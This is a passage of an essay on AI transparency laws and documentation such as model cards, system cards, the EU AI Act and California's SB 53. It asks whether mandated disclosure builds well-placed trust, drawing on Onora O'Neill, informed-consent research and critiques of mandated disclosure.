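# Does mandated AI transparency produce warranted trust or defensive box-ticking?

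## What do AI transparency rules require?

AI transparency rules are laws that require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to disclose information about it to the public, regulators, business customers or the people it affects. Most are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws on the most capable models in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. A disclosure can be as short as a one-line notice that a customer is talking to a machine, or as long as a safety report of more than a hundred pages. Legislators have often given public trust as a reason for requiring these disclosures.

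Suppose a woman wants to use a chatbot to keep track of her father's medicines. She opens the long safety document that the company behind it has published. It contains test scores, accounts of staff trying to provoke harmful answers, a description of the safeguards, and the company's view that the remaining risk is low. She must use it to judge how far to trust the chatbot's answers about drug doses and the company's claims about the chatbot. The document could help with only one of these judgements. It could also make her more confident without giving her better reason to be.

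Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability of a person, organisation or system in a given task, whether or not anyone trusts it. A mechanic who repairs brakes properly is trustworthy with brakes even if he has no customers. Trust is the attitude of a customer who expects good work and drives off without checking it. Her trust is warranted if it rests on good evidence of his trustworthiness and would change if that evidence changed. For example, she might trust him because his last two repairs held, but go elsewhere if the third failed. Reliance is acting on what someone or something provides, which people can do without trust. A driver who breaks down at midnight near the only open garage relies on it, whatever he thinks of it. Trust calibration is the match between trust and actual performance. A customer's trust is well calibrated if she trusts this mechanic with brakes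 but not with electrics, and is right about both.

Box-ticking is compliance that meets the form of a duty but gives the intended reader nothing to judge by, as when an apprentice ticks every item on an inspection sheet before the car is on the lift. Defensive disclosure is meant to protect the discloser from lawsuits. For example, a garage might print "customer advised of brake wear" on every invoice, which tells a customer nothing about her own brakes. She can use assessable information, meaning information she can check or challenge, such as a brake-pad thickness that another garage could measure.

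### From voluntary documents to legal duties

The documents that legislators now require began in 2018 as proposals from researchers, many of them at technology companies. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its model from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for the data behind an AI model answers questions in seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what is in it, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers. Gebru and colleagues did not want people to treat the questions as a checklist, and they opposed automating the answers because they expected much of the benefit to come from making the creators think. They also said that a datasheet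 does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

*FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), addressed trust more directly. It borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer describes a product's lineage and testing, often without any legal duty to do so. The abstract conflates two aims, since such a declaration covers what makes a product "worthy of consumers' trust", while the proposed factsheets are to "help increase trust in AI services". A supplier could increase trust in a product that doesn't deserve it, and this remains possible under legislation that has adopted the idea.

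The most influential of the proposals was the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, had in mind cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face commercial recognition software failed to detect, and who then helped to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no document that would have warned them. A model card was to be that document, one or two pages long, with nine sections:

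- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors likely to change performance, such as demographic group, camera or lighting
- metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data, as far as the developer can disclose it
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses are the central part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to report error rates for each group and for combinations of groups, and they gave two examples. The first was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, so a buyer whose users include many older men would know to be careful. The second was a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version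 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the card showed those results beside version five's better ones. This information is assessable in a strong sense, because anyone with access to the model and a suitable test set could repeat the comparison.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term, and suggested using outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

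System cards came after model cards and cover more. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) traces the term to a February 2022 post by Meta. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), Meta reasoned that a card for a single model misses what a product does, because products usually combine several models and the same image classifier may help to remove harmful posts in one product and rank a news feed in another. OpenAI told the agency that usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse also shape a system's effects. A system card therefore covers the deployed product, its safety tests and its safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues defined the fields of the model card, but no single paper did the same for system cards. Among newer proposals, *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) would add a running, machine-readable record of hazards found and fixed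 in each version. In practice, the leading developers now use the name for the long report they publish with a new model.

All of this was voluntary and uneven. NTIA cited Meta as an example. The model card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source (67% from one filtered web collection, 4.5% from the code site GitHub, and so on), while the documentation for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix" of public data. NTIA observed that readers of such documents cannot easily tell whether a company is hiding information or does not have it.

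In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, describes the requirements as writing the companies' voluntary agreements into law. The statute also adopts the researchers' format, so a developer complies if it puts the required information in "a system card or model card." New York's law has the same clause, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

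Lawmakers kept more of the format than of the contents. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, defined as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish a transparency report with seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Neither list requires developers to report how often the model is wrong, or for whom, so a fully compliant report could contain no figure on drug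 doses.

### The main duties in December 2026

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose different information to three audiences. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results and give it to regulators on request. They must give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the training content, on an official template. Providers of most open-source models just have to publish that summary and keep a copyright policy.

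Article 50 of the same act deals with labelling. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* separate the duties of providers, who make AI systems, from those of deployers, who use them. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, about AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it, and about tools that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

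The EU changed several of the act's dates in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a grace period that has just ended. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, and the act sets the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models.

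California has three laws. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Besides the transparency report, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. These include risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redaction. They report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and these reports are exempt from public-records requests. AB 2013, which took effect the same day, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

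The third, the California AI Transparency Act, concerns the origin of images, video and audio. The state rewrote it on 30 September 2026 through SB 1000. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the act used to cover only systems with over a million monthly users and now covers any generative system open to the public in California. Providers must embed a hidden label giving their name, the system, the time and an identifier, and must offer a free tool that reads it. They no longer have to offer users a visible label, so a viewer may have to suspect a picture and check it to learn where it came from.

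New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that the draft lacked "adequate specificity", and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

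Two older American rules are narrower. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants. A federal certification rule, since repealed, required makers of health-record software to supply what were effectively model cards for their predictive tools.

| Rule | Who must disclose what | For whom | From when | Penalty or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models: technical documentation and a training-content summary | Regulators and client companies; the public gets the summary | 2 August 2025; models already on the market by 2 August 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
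| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers: notice of AI interaction, machine-readable marks. Deployers: notice of deepfakes, unreviewed AI text, emotion and biometric tools | Users and audiences | 2 August 2026; marks on older systems by 2 December 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: transparency and incident reports. Large ones: also a safety framework and risk summaries | The public; incidents go to the state | 1 January 2026 | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation |
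| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI: documentation of training data | The public | 1 January 2026 | None in the act itself |
| California AI Transparency Act, with SB 1000 | Makers of generative systems: hidden origin labels and a free checking tool | Anyone who runs the tool | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | $5,000 per violation in the original act; $50,000 for falsely claiming the assistive-technology exemption |
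| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers: transparency and incident reports. Large ones: also a safety framework | The public; incidents go to the state | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers: safety frameworks and incident reports | The public and the state | 1 January 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools: summary of a bias audit, notice to candidates | Candidates and the public | Enforced from July 2023 | $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones |
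| US health-software certification rule | Makers of certified health-record software: details of each predictive tool they supply | Clinicians and hospitals | 1 January 2025; since repealed | Loss of certification |

### Three kinds of disclosure

These duties call for three kinds of information, and several laws mix them.

Some required disclosures give facts about a system, such as its data, purpose and performance. Article 53, AB 2013 and the health-software rule require disclosures of this kind, and SB 53 requires a list of uses and restrictions. The bias audit under Local Law 144 also fits this category. It is perhaps the legal requirement most similar to the original model card, because employers must publish selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two. An outsider with access to the system can test at least some of these facts, though an error rate is easier to test than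 a description of training data.

Other disclosures concern a developer's safety practice. California, New York and Illinois require frameworks that describe how a company intends to assess dangers, when it would hold a model back and who inside the company decides. Incident reports show how those plans worked in practice. Outsiders can test little of this, because the events take place inside the company. Only employees, auditors or investigators can establish, for example, whether staff delayed a launch after a worrying result. SB 53 responds to this difficulty by protecting whistleblowers and by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

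AI-use disclosure, the simplest of the three, means telling people that a machine produced a picture, wrote a text or is answering their questions. Article 50 and the California AI Transparency Act are mainly about this, and Local Law 144 includes it in the notice to job candidates. Readers learn where something came from but not whether it is any good, so they have to judge its quality from what they already believe about AI. The label on the medicines chatbot would be accurate but would not help answer the question about doses.

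### The promise of trust

Officials present trust as one of the aims of these rules. One of SB 53's findings reads, "Greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust." When Governor Newsom signed the bill, he described it as legislation that "builds public trust" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The European Commission's guidelines say that labelling will help people to "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI".

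California and the European Commission promise different things. Newsom promises more trust, which is good only if the companies deserve more than they now get. By the Commission's more careful wording, taken literally, the rules would also succeed if people came to trust a bad system less. Its officials do not always keep to that wording. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) that the guidelines support making AI systems "more transparent and trustworthy". A label does not make a chatbot more competent, though disclosure might improve systems indirectly if companies fix what they would be embarrassed to publish. That claim about company behaviour needs its own evidence. The think tank interface told the Commission that disclosure of the Article 50 kind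 is necessary but not sufficient for trust in AI systems.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who led the expert group behind SB 53, preferred the phrase "trust but verify". The act does less to support verification than trust. A large developer must report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing its model, but on a plain reading it may report that they were not involved at all. California enacted a framework for independent verification of AI only in 2026, a year after SB 53, through two bills that WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the most discussed of the session.

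## When does information give people good reason to trust?

More public trust, which Governor Newsom promised SB 53 would bring, is an odd thing to want for its own sake. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while he took billions of dollars from them, and trusting him more would only have increased their losses. The philosopher Onora O'Neill uses his case in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) to argue that people should want well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. She has been making this argument since her BBC Reith Lectures in 2002, and others have applied it to AI. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, Spiegelhalter (2018) told a machine-learning conference that organisations should not aim to "increase trust".

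O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* starts from the point that nobody can obtain trust directly, because it is for others to give. A company controls how it behaves and what evidence it offers of its behaviour, and people decide whether to trust it. They decide well if they can judge whether it is honest in its claims, competent at the task in question, and reliably both. These judgements are narrow. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a collection of excerpts from the Reith Lectures, O'Neill says she might trust her family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

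Opinion polls blur such distinctions. In 2007 Ipsos MORI found that 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but neither figure helps anyone judge a particular doctor or journalist. According to a note in O'Neill's *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), consumer rankings help people to place trust only if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. A chatbot's app-store score probably meets neither condition, since reviewers choose themselves and the developer can change the model between reviews.

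Trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust, partly because dishonest people have to look honest to succeed. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients presumably thought they had good reason to trust her. Similarly, a careful AI developer and a careless one can both publish a hundred pages on safety, so readers cannot tell which kind a company is merely from the fact that it has published them.

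O'Neill concluded that transparency campaigns have the wrong target. They reduce secrecy, but deception is what destroys trust, and a company can deceive people in a document that anyone can read. Publication may even make writers less candid. Her examples include head teachers and employers who write bland references. She thinks it helps when people can trace a particular claim to a particular source and check that source: "Well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." Her model is conversation. Socrates wrote nothing down because he worried that written words would reach people who could not question their author.

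An auditor can check a company, but someone must then decide whether the auditor is any good, and O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians. Checking has to stop somewhere, so information cannot replace trust, though it can let a person place her trust where she is better able to judge. The woman with the medicines chatbot cannot check what it says about drugs, but she can ask a pharmacist who has been right about her father's tablets for years.

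The weakest part of O'Neill's case is her use of polls. In 2009 she called it startling that polls had shown declining trust across the decades in which accountability grew stricter. But she had already argued in the Reith Lectures that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, because many people who say they distrust big institutions keep using them when they have alternatives. By 2017 she was saying that the polls had changed little. Even a real decline could have many causes, so the polls do not show that transparency damages trust. Her main argument does not depend on them, because information that readers cannot check gives them little reason to trust anyone, whether or not trust is declining.

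### The lesson of the consent form

Medicine, where O'Neill developed much of this argument, has long experience of telling laypeople difficult things, though doctors once made little effort to do so. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of American doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient.

The remedy was informed consent, which on the standard view is valid if the patient is capable of deciding, has enough information and chooses voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* connects this view with a large literature since the 1970s. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp call this kind of consent autonomous authorisation, meaning that a patient who understands the proposal intentionally permits it without being controlled by anyone. An American doctor who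 operates without informed consent may be sued for negligence or battery.

Informed consent is usually justified as respect for autonomy, but O'Neill doubts this justification. Thomas explains why in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, a review of O'Neill's 2002 book of the same name. Sick people who want to get better and are choosing among a few treatments their doctors have described hardly seem to be conducting experiments in living. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill prefers the simpler justification that informed consent assures patients that nobody has deceived or coerced them.

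Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, went further, arguing that no form could make consent fully specific. People consent to an action under a particular description. Giving blood can also be described as handing over DNA, but a man who agrees to give blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to let anyone sequence his DNA. His consent does not cover everything the act involves or leads to, and no form, however long, could list all of that.

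They also rejected the view of communication behind long forms, in which a doctor puts information into a document and the patient takes it out. Informing someone is an act between two people, and it can fail even when every fact is on the page. A doctor who reads out forty side effects to a frightened patient has disclosed them all, but whether he has informed her depends on what she already knows, what she wants to find out and whether she can stop him to ask questions.

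Manson and O'Neill propose treating consent as a waiver. Surgeons have a duty not to cut people open. A patient who consents to the removal of her appendix waives that duty for this surgeon and this operation, but his other duties remain, including the duty not to lie to her. She needs to know which protection she is giving up and what for. That takes far less information than a complete account of the surgery, but the information must be true and she must understand it.

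*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's diagnosis of the standard view but rejects her more modest aim for consent as inadequate. One reason to find that aim inadequate is that a doctor could deceive and coerce nobody and still leave out the one fact that would have changed the patient's mind. Another is that a waiver requires some understanding. If a woman joins a drug trial without realising that she may get a placebo, it is hard to say that she has waived her claim to ordinary treatment, whatever she signed.

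Many people do sign without realising it. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had joined trials or enrolled their children:

| What participants had to understand or do | Share who managed it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
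| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

More than a third of participants had a therapeutic misconception, which Tam and colleagues define as being unaware that the treatment might fail. Other researchers use the term for participants' certainty that they will get the new treatment. Participants' understanding had not improved in thirty years.

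The averages include some very poor results. In a trial described in *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?*, staff in Burkina Faso explained to families that different groups of children would get different medicines. Only 41 of 162 respondents remembered this, and some of those 41 believed that a child's constitution or illness had determined the treatment, although it was assigned at random.

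Some of the studies behind these figures tested memory as well as understanding. Some researchers questioned people straight after they had consented, but in the largest study, with 1,789 participants, the interviews came about five years after the trial. The thirty-year trend covers only ordinary practice, because Tam and colleagues excluded studies that tried out better ways of informing people.

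Shorter or clearer forms may not solve the problem. In *Challenges in informed consent decision-making in Korean clinical research*, one participant reported taking in only 10% of a dense form of more than ten pages. Some of those interviewed wanted less text, while others wanted more, to explain the medical terms. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, patients had helped to design the trial's materials, but most of those interviewed still misunderstood randomisation or the trial's procedures.

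However, every participant in a study of diabetes in pregnancy, reported in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, understood that treatment was allocated at random. The advice collected in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* includes plain writing, but much of it is about how to talk with people, such as giving them time, inviting questions, repeating the main points and checking what they have understood. This fits Manson and O'Neill's view, although it is advice and not a controlled comparison of forms with conversations.

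Most readers of a system card have less reason to pay attention than trial participants do, and they have nobody to ask, while participants usually have someone. O'Neill also argued in the Reith Lectures that informed consent presupposes trust and cannot create it from nothing. A patient who accepts a surgeon's explanation already trusts the surgeon to explain honestly. Similarly, a reader who believes a developer's account of its own safety tests already trusts the developer to report them honestly.

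### Four tests for a disclosure

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, turned ideas like these into a practical standard. O'Neill belonged to the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on when scientists should share their data. "Mere disclosure of data has very little value per se", it warns, and it sets four requirements:

- **Accessible:** people can readily find the information.
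- **Intelligible:** those who want to understand or scrutinise it can follow it, which means that different audiences may need different versions.
- **Assessable:** recipients can judge whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, whether its source is competent, and who funded the work.
- **Usable:** others can put it to work for purposes of their own.

Whether a disclosure passes these tests depends on the reader. The model card for Meta's LLaMA breaks down the training data by source. Anyone could find this breakdown, and an engineer could understand it and use it, for instance to plan her own training mixture. She would have more trouble assessing it, because only Meta knows what data it used, but she could train a small model on similar data and see whether the results were plausible. The LLaMA 2 documentation refers to a "new mix" of public data. That phrase is just as easy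 to find and easier for a layperson to understand, but it gives nobody anything to use or check.

Neither disclosure helps the woman with the medicines chatbot. Suppose its system card said, "The model gave safe answers to 96% of medication questions in our internal evaluation." She can find the sentence and knows every word in it. To use it, she would need to know whether the questions resembled hers, which concern an old man on several drugs at once. She would also need to know whether "safe" meant that the answer was correct or only that the chatbot told people to see a doctor. To assess the claim, she would have to find out who wrote the questions and who marked the answers.

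Even if the company published the questions, answers and marking scheme, she could not judge them, but a hospital pharmacist could, and could then tell her the result in terms she understood. The Royal Society similarly expected that in science only an expert would be likely to be able to judge whether a source is competent, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, would have to rely on peer review.

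Suppose the next sentence of the card is "We judge the remaining risk to be low." This is worse, because the daughter cannot tell what the risk is low compared with, and neither can the pharmacist unless the company explains what result would have led it to say "high". By contrast, a buyer can understand the error rate for older men on the smile detector's model card, check that rate on his own photographs and decide not to use the detector in a care home.

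Disclosure can work very well when it gives competent readers something to check. In May 2011 an unusual strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg, made about 4,000 people ill and killed more than 50. The Royal Society describes how scientists in China and Germany released a draft of its genome under an open licence. Within a day other researchers had assembled it, and within a week they had filed two dozen analyses that helped to contain the outbreak. These researchers had the skill and motive to help, but they also needed the raw data, because a summary assuring them that the genome was under investigation would have given them nothing to analyse.

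Meeting the four tests is expensive. In *An intelligently open enterprise*, Collins (2012), who served on the working group, put the cost of preparing data properly at between 1% and 10% of research funding and wrote that large-scale disclosure usually cannot meet the tests. The Royal Society says that preparing data for the public takes far more effort than preparing it for fellow specialists. A law that specifies what companies must publish, but not who should be able to use it, lets them skip this preparation.

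### Reasons to disclose that do not depend on trust

None of this entitles companies to keep quiet. The doctors of 1961 wronged the patients whose diagnoses they withheld, including those who trusted them completely. A patient has a claim to know that she has cancer because it is her life, whether or not the news improves her trust in doctors. O'Neill could agree with much of this, since a doctor who lets a patient believe she is well deceives her.

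The argument also has a democratic version. The Royal Society says that citizens have paid for publicly funded research through their taxes, and it criticises climate researchers at the University of East Anglia for failing to respond to repeated requests for the data behind their publications. The taxpayers' claim applies poorly to AI, because most frontier models are privately funded. Exposure to risk is a better basis for claiming a right to information. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, and the potential victims never agreed to these risks and cannot each be asked for consent. Thomas notes that O'Neill's remedies apply less to issues of this kind, such as genetically modified food, which affect whole groups rather than identifiable patients. Voters who object to a collective risk have to act through politics, and they need to know about the risk to do so. O'Neill herself doubted that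 democratic debate or the British press could serve this purpose.

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be open or transparent. He uses climate science as his case and argues from the various ways laypeople learn from experts. Even if he is right about climate science, his conclusion would be hard to extend to AI companies. Many independent scientists can examine a claim about the climate, but outsiders often cannot examine an unreleased model, and the company that describes it is also selling it.

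I think the argument from rights succeeds, but it supports less than legislators tend to claim. If people have a right of access, a company can satisfy it by publishing a document that hardly anyone understands, and officials should then stop saying that the document builds trust. If people have a right to be informed, in Manson and O'Neill's sense, most of the documents the new laws require will not satisfy it.

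Disclosure may also make companies behave better, whether or not it increases trust. In a 2009 lecture, O'Neill distinguishes two uses of accountability: it gives institutions an incentive to act well, and it gives outsiders evidence for judging them. The incentive can work even if the public never reads the disclosures. Once a developer publishes a safety framework, its employees, its rivals and the state attorney general can hold it to that standard. This is the strongest defence of laws like SB 53, but it requires at least one competent reader who can find out what the company did and has the power to impose consequences.

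O'Neill warned against splitting the two uses into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". The EU's AI Act comes close to this, because regulators can ask for a model's technical documentation while the public gets a summary of its training content. Separate versions make sense under the Royal Society's standard, which requires information to suit its audience. The danger is that only the regulators' version contains anything a reader could check.

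People affected by an AI system's decisions may instead need a way to challenge them. Walmsley argues in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that being able to do so can serve justice and fairness even where nobody fully understands how the system works. A rejected job applicant may care more about having a human review her application than about reading the model card. But she has to know that software was involved, so even this approach requires a little disclosure.

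### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers deny that people can trust an AI system at all. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Someone whose trust is broken can reasonably feel betrayed, for example when a friend reveals his secret. A driver who merely relies on his car is disappointed when it will not start, but it would be strange for him to demand an apology from it. On this view, people only rely on a chatbot, and any trust they have is in the people who made it.

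Other philosophers still speak of trusting AI but change what trust requires. Some credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Others say that to trust a system is to give it discretion over a task, while its designers are responsible for the result. A third proposal drops the requirement of goodwill and defines trust as relying on a system without monitoring it. This definition requires little, but monitoring matters, because a user who has stopped checking a system's answers is in more danger than one who still checks them.

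This question is harder to answer for chatbots than for cars because chatbots talk. *'You have to put a lot of trust in me'*, a paper on mental-health apps, examines whether a user called Kyle can legitimately trust Alex, a virtual agent. Kyle might well feel betrayed if Alex let him down, but that would reflect his expectations and would not show that Alex had ever made a commitment to him.

The answer affects what companies ought to disclose. If people can rely on a system but not trust it, they mainly need evidence of how well it performs. Durán and Pozzi contrast two ways of getting this evidence. Advocates of transparency want to reveal the algorithm's inner workings, while computational reliabilists accept that these may stay opaque and look for outward signs of reliability, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific practice. The reliabilist approach is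 more useful to the daughter, because a record of the chatbot's errors on similar questions would help her a good deal in judging its answer about doses, while a diagram of its architecture would not help at all.

Honesty still matters, because somebody has to report that record. Spiegelhalter's *Should We Trust Algorithms?* distinguishes the trustworthiness of claims made by an algorithm from that of claims made about it, and proposes a four-phase evaluation like the one for new medicines. The chatbot's answer about a dose is a claim made by the algorithm, while the company's 96% figure is a claim about it. The two need different evidence, and one can be well supported without the other. The daughter could reasonably rely on the chatbot's answers, even if she had no reason to trust the company, if independent pharmacists had tested it thoroughly on questions like hers and found it accurate.

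The answer also affects who takes the blame. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose and her father ends up in hospital, the company's staff can apologise, pay compensation or decide to be more careful, but the software cannot. The term "trustworthy AI" is harmless as shorthand for systems that work, but it misleads when it draws attention away from the people who chose what to test, what to publish and when to release the product.

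## What did disclosure laws achieve before AI?

Legislators required lenders, doctors, restaurants and factories to publish information about themselves long before anyone proposed model cards for AI. The US federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005, according to a count reported in The American Prospect. Researchers have since studied the effects of disclosure laws and found less encouraging results than their number would suggest.

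Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) make the broadest case against these laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. The two law professors searched the statutes of California, Illinois and Michigan and found several hundred disclosure mandates. Such rules bind mortgage lenders, hospitals, pawnshops, dog breeders and halal food dealers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to lawmakers requiring one party to give another a standard package of facts and expecting the recipient to choose better as a result, though they do not deny that information can help people decide. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book that grew out of the article, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

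### Why legislators like disclosure and readers ignore it

Disclosure laws appeal to legislators because the government spends almost nothing and the visible cost falls on the party that the public already blames. Supporters of free markets can accept these laws because they leave prices and products alone, and people who care about autonomy can accept them because individuals still make the choice. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which required American lenders to state their interest rates and fees, passed the Senate 92 to 0.

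Supporters of mandatory disclosure rarely treat its failures as evidence against it, because they can always conclude that the form needs improving. American mortgage lenders already had to make many disclosures when borrowers took out the loans that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Congress responded to the crisis in part by requiring lenders to disclose a more complete version of the interest rate three days before the deal.

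Mandates also tend to grow, because scandals give legislators reasons to add items and nobody campaigns to remove them. Asking readers what they want does not shorten the list, because they ask for nearly everything. In one large study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 76% of patients wanted to hear about any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. But when a Minnesota institute published a 16-page comparison of 38 health plans on 20 measures, consumers found it cumbersome.

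A company that wants to comply well still faces difficult choices about what to disclose and how to measure it. Aspirin has more than twenty possible side effects, from heartburn to a ruptured stomach, and a doctor has to decide which ones a reasonable patient would want to know about. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics, but they report totals rather than rates, so a large safe campus can look worse than a small dangerous one. A college that hires more police and encourages students to report assaults will also record more assaults. The same could happen with AI incident reports, since a developer that looks hard for failures will find more of them.

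Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the most serious problem is that disclosures accumulate. They imagine a man, Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he comes across. In one day he reads the warnings on his daily medication, the sticker on the toaster cord, a news site's terms of service (3,350 words), a form about his flu shot and the pharmacy's privacy notice (2,023 words). In the evening he falls asleep reading the papers for refinancing his house. Many of these documents might be worth reading if Chris had nothing else to do. But legislators consider them one at a time, and nobody is responsible for the total amount.

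In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that the privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites would take an average of ten minutes each to read at 250 words a minute. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reports that the average American visited an estimated 1,462 websites a year, so reading every policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. At the same speed, the woman with the medicines chatbot would need two hours and forty minutes to read a hundred-page system card with 400 words to the page.

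McDonald and Cranor's figure of 244 hours a year is the time a conscientious person would need to read privacy policies as the theory of disclosure expects. Nobody spends that long, and they did not suppose that anyone did. The figure also assumes that everybody reads alone. If one competent reader studies a policy and warns everyone else about it, the time needed per person is tiny. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument has a similar limit. Most of their evidence is about individuals making decisions, and they offer much less on companies that behave differently because a journalist or a rival is reading. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they overreach and ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work.

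### How users and disclosers respond to each other

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil acknowledge many of the same failures but ask what the successes have in common. They describe an "action cycle" in their book *Full Disclosure* and illustrate it in *What Makes Transparency Work?* (2009) with the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants display.

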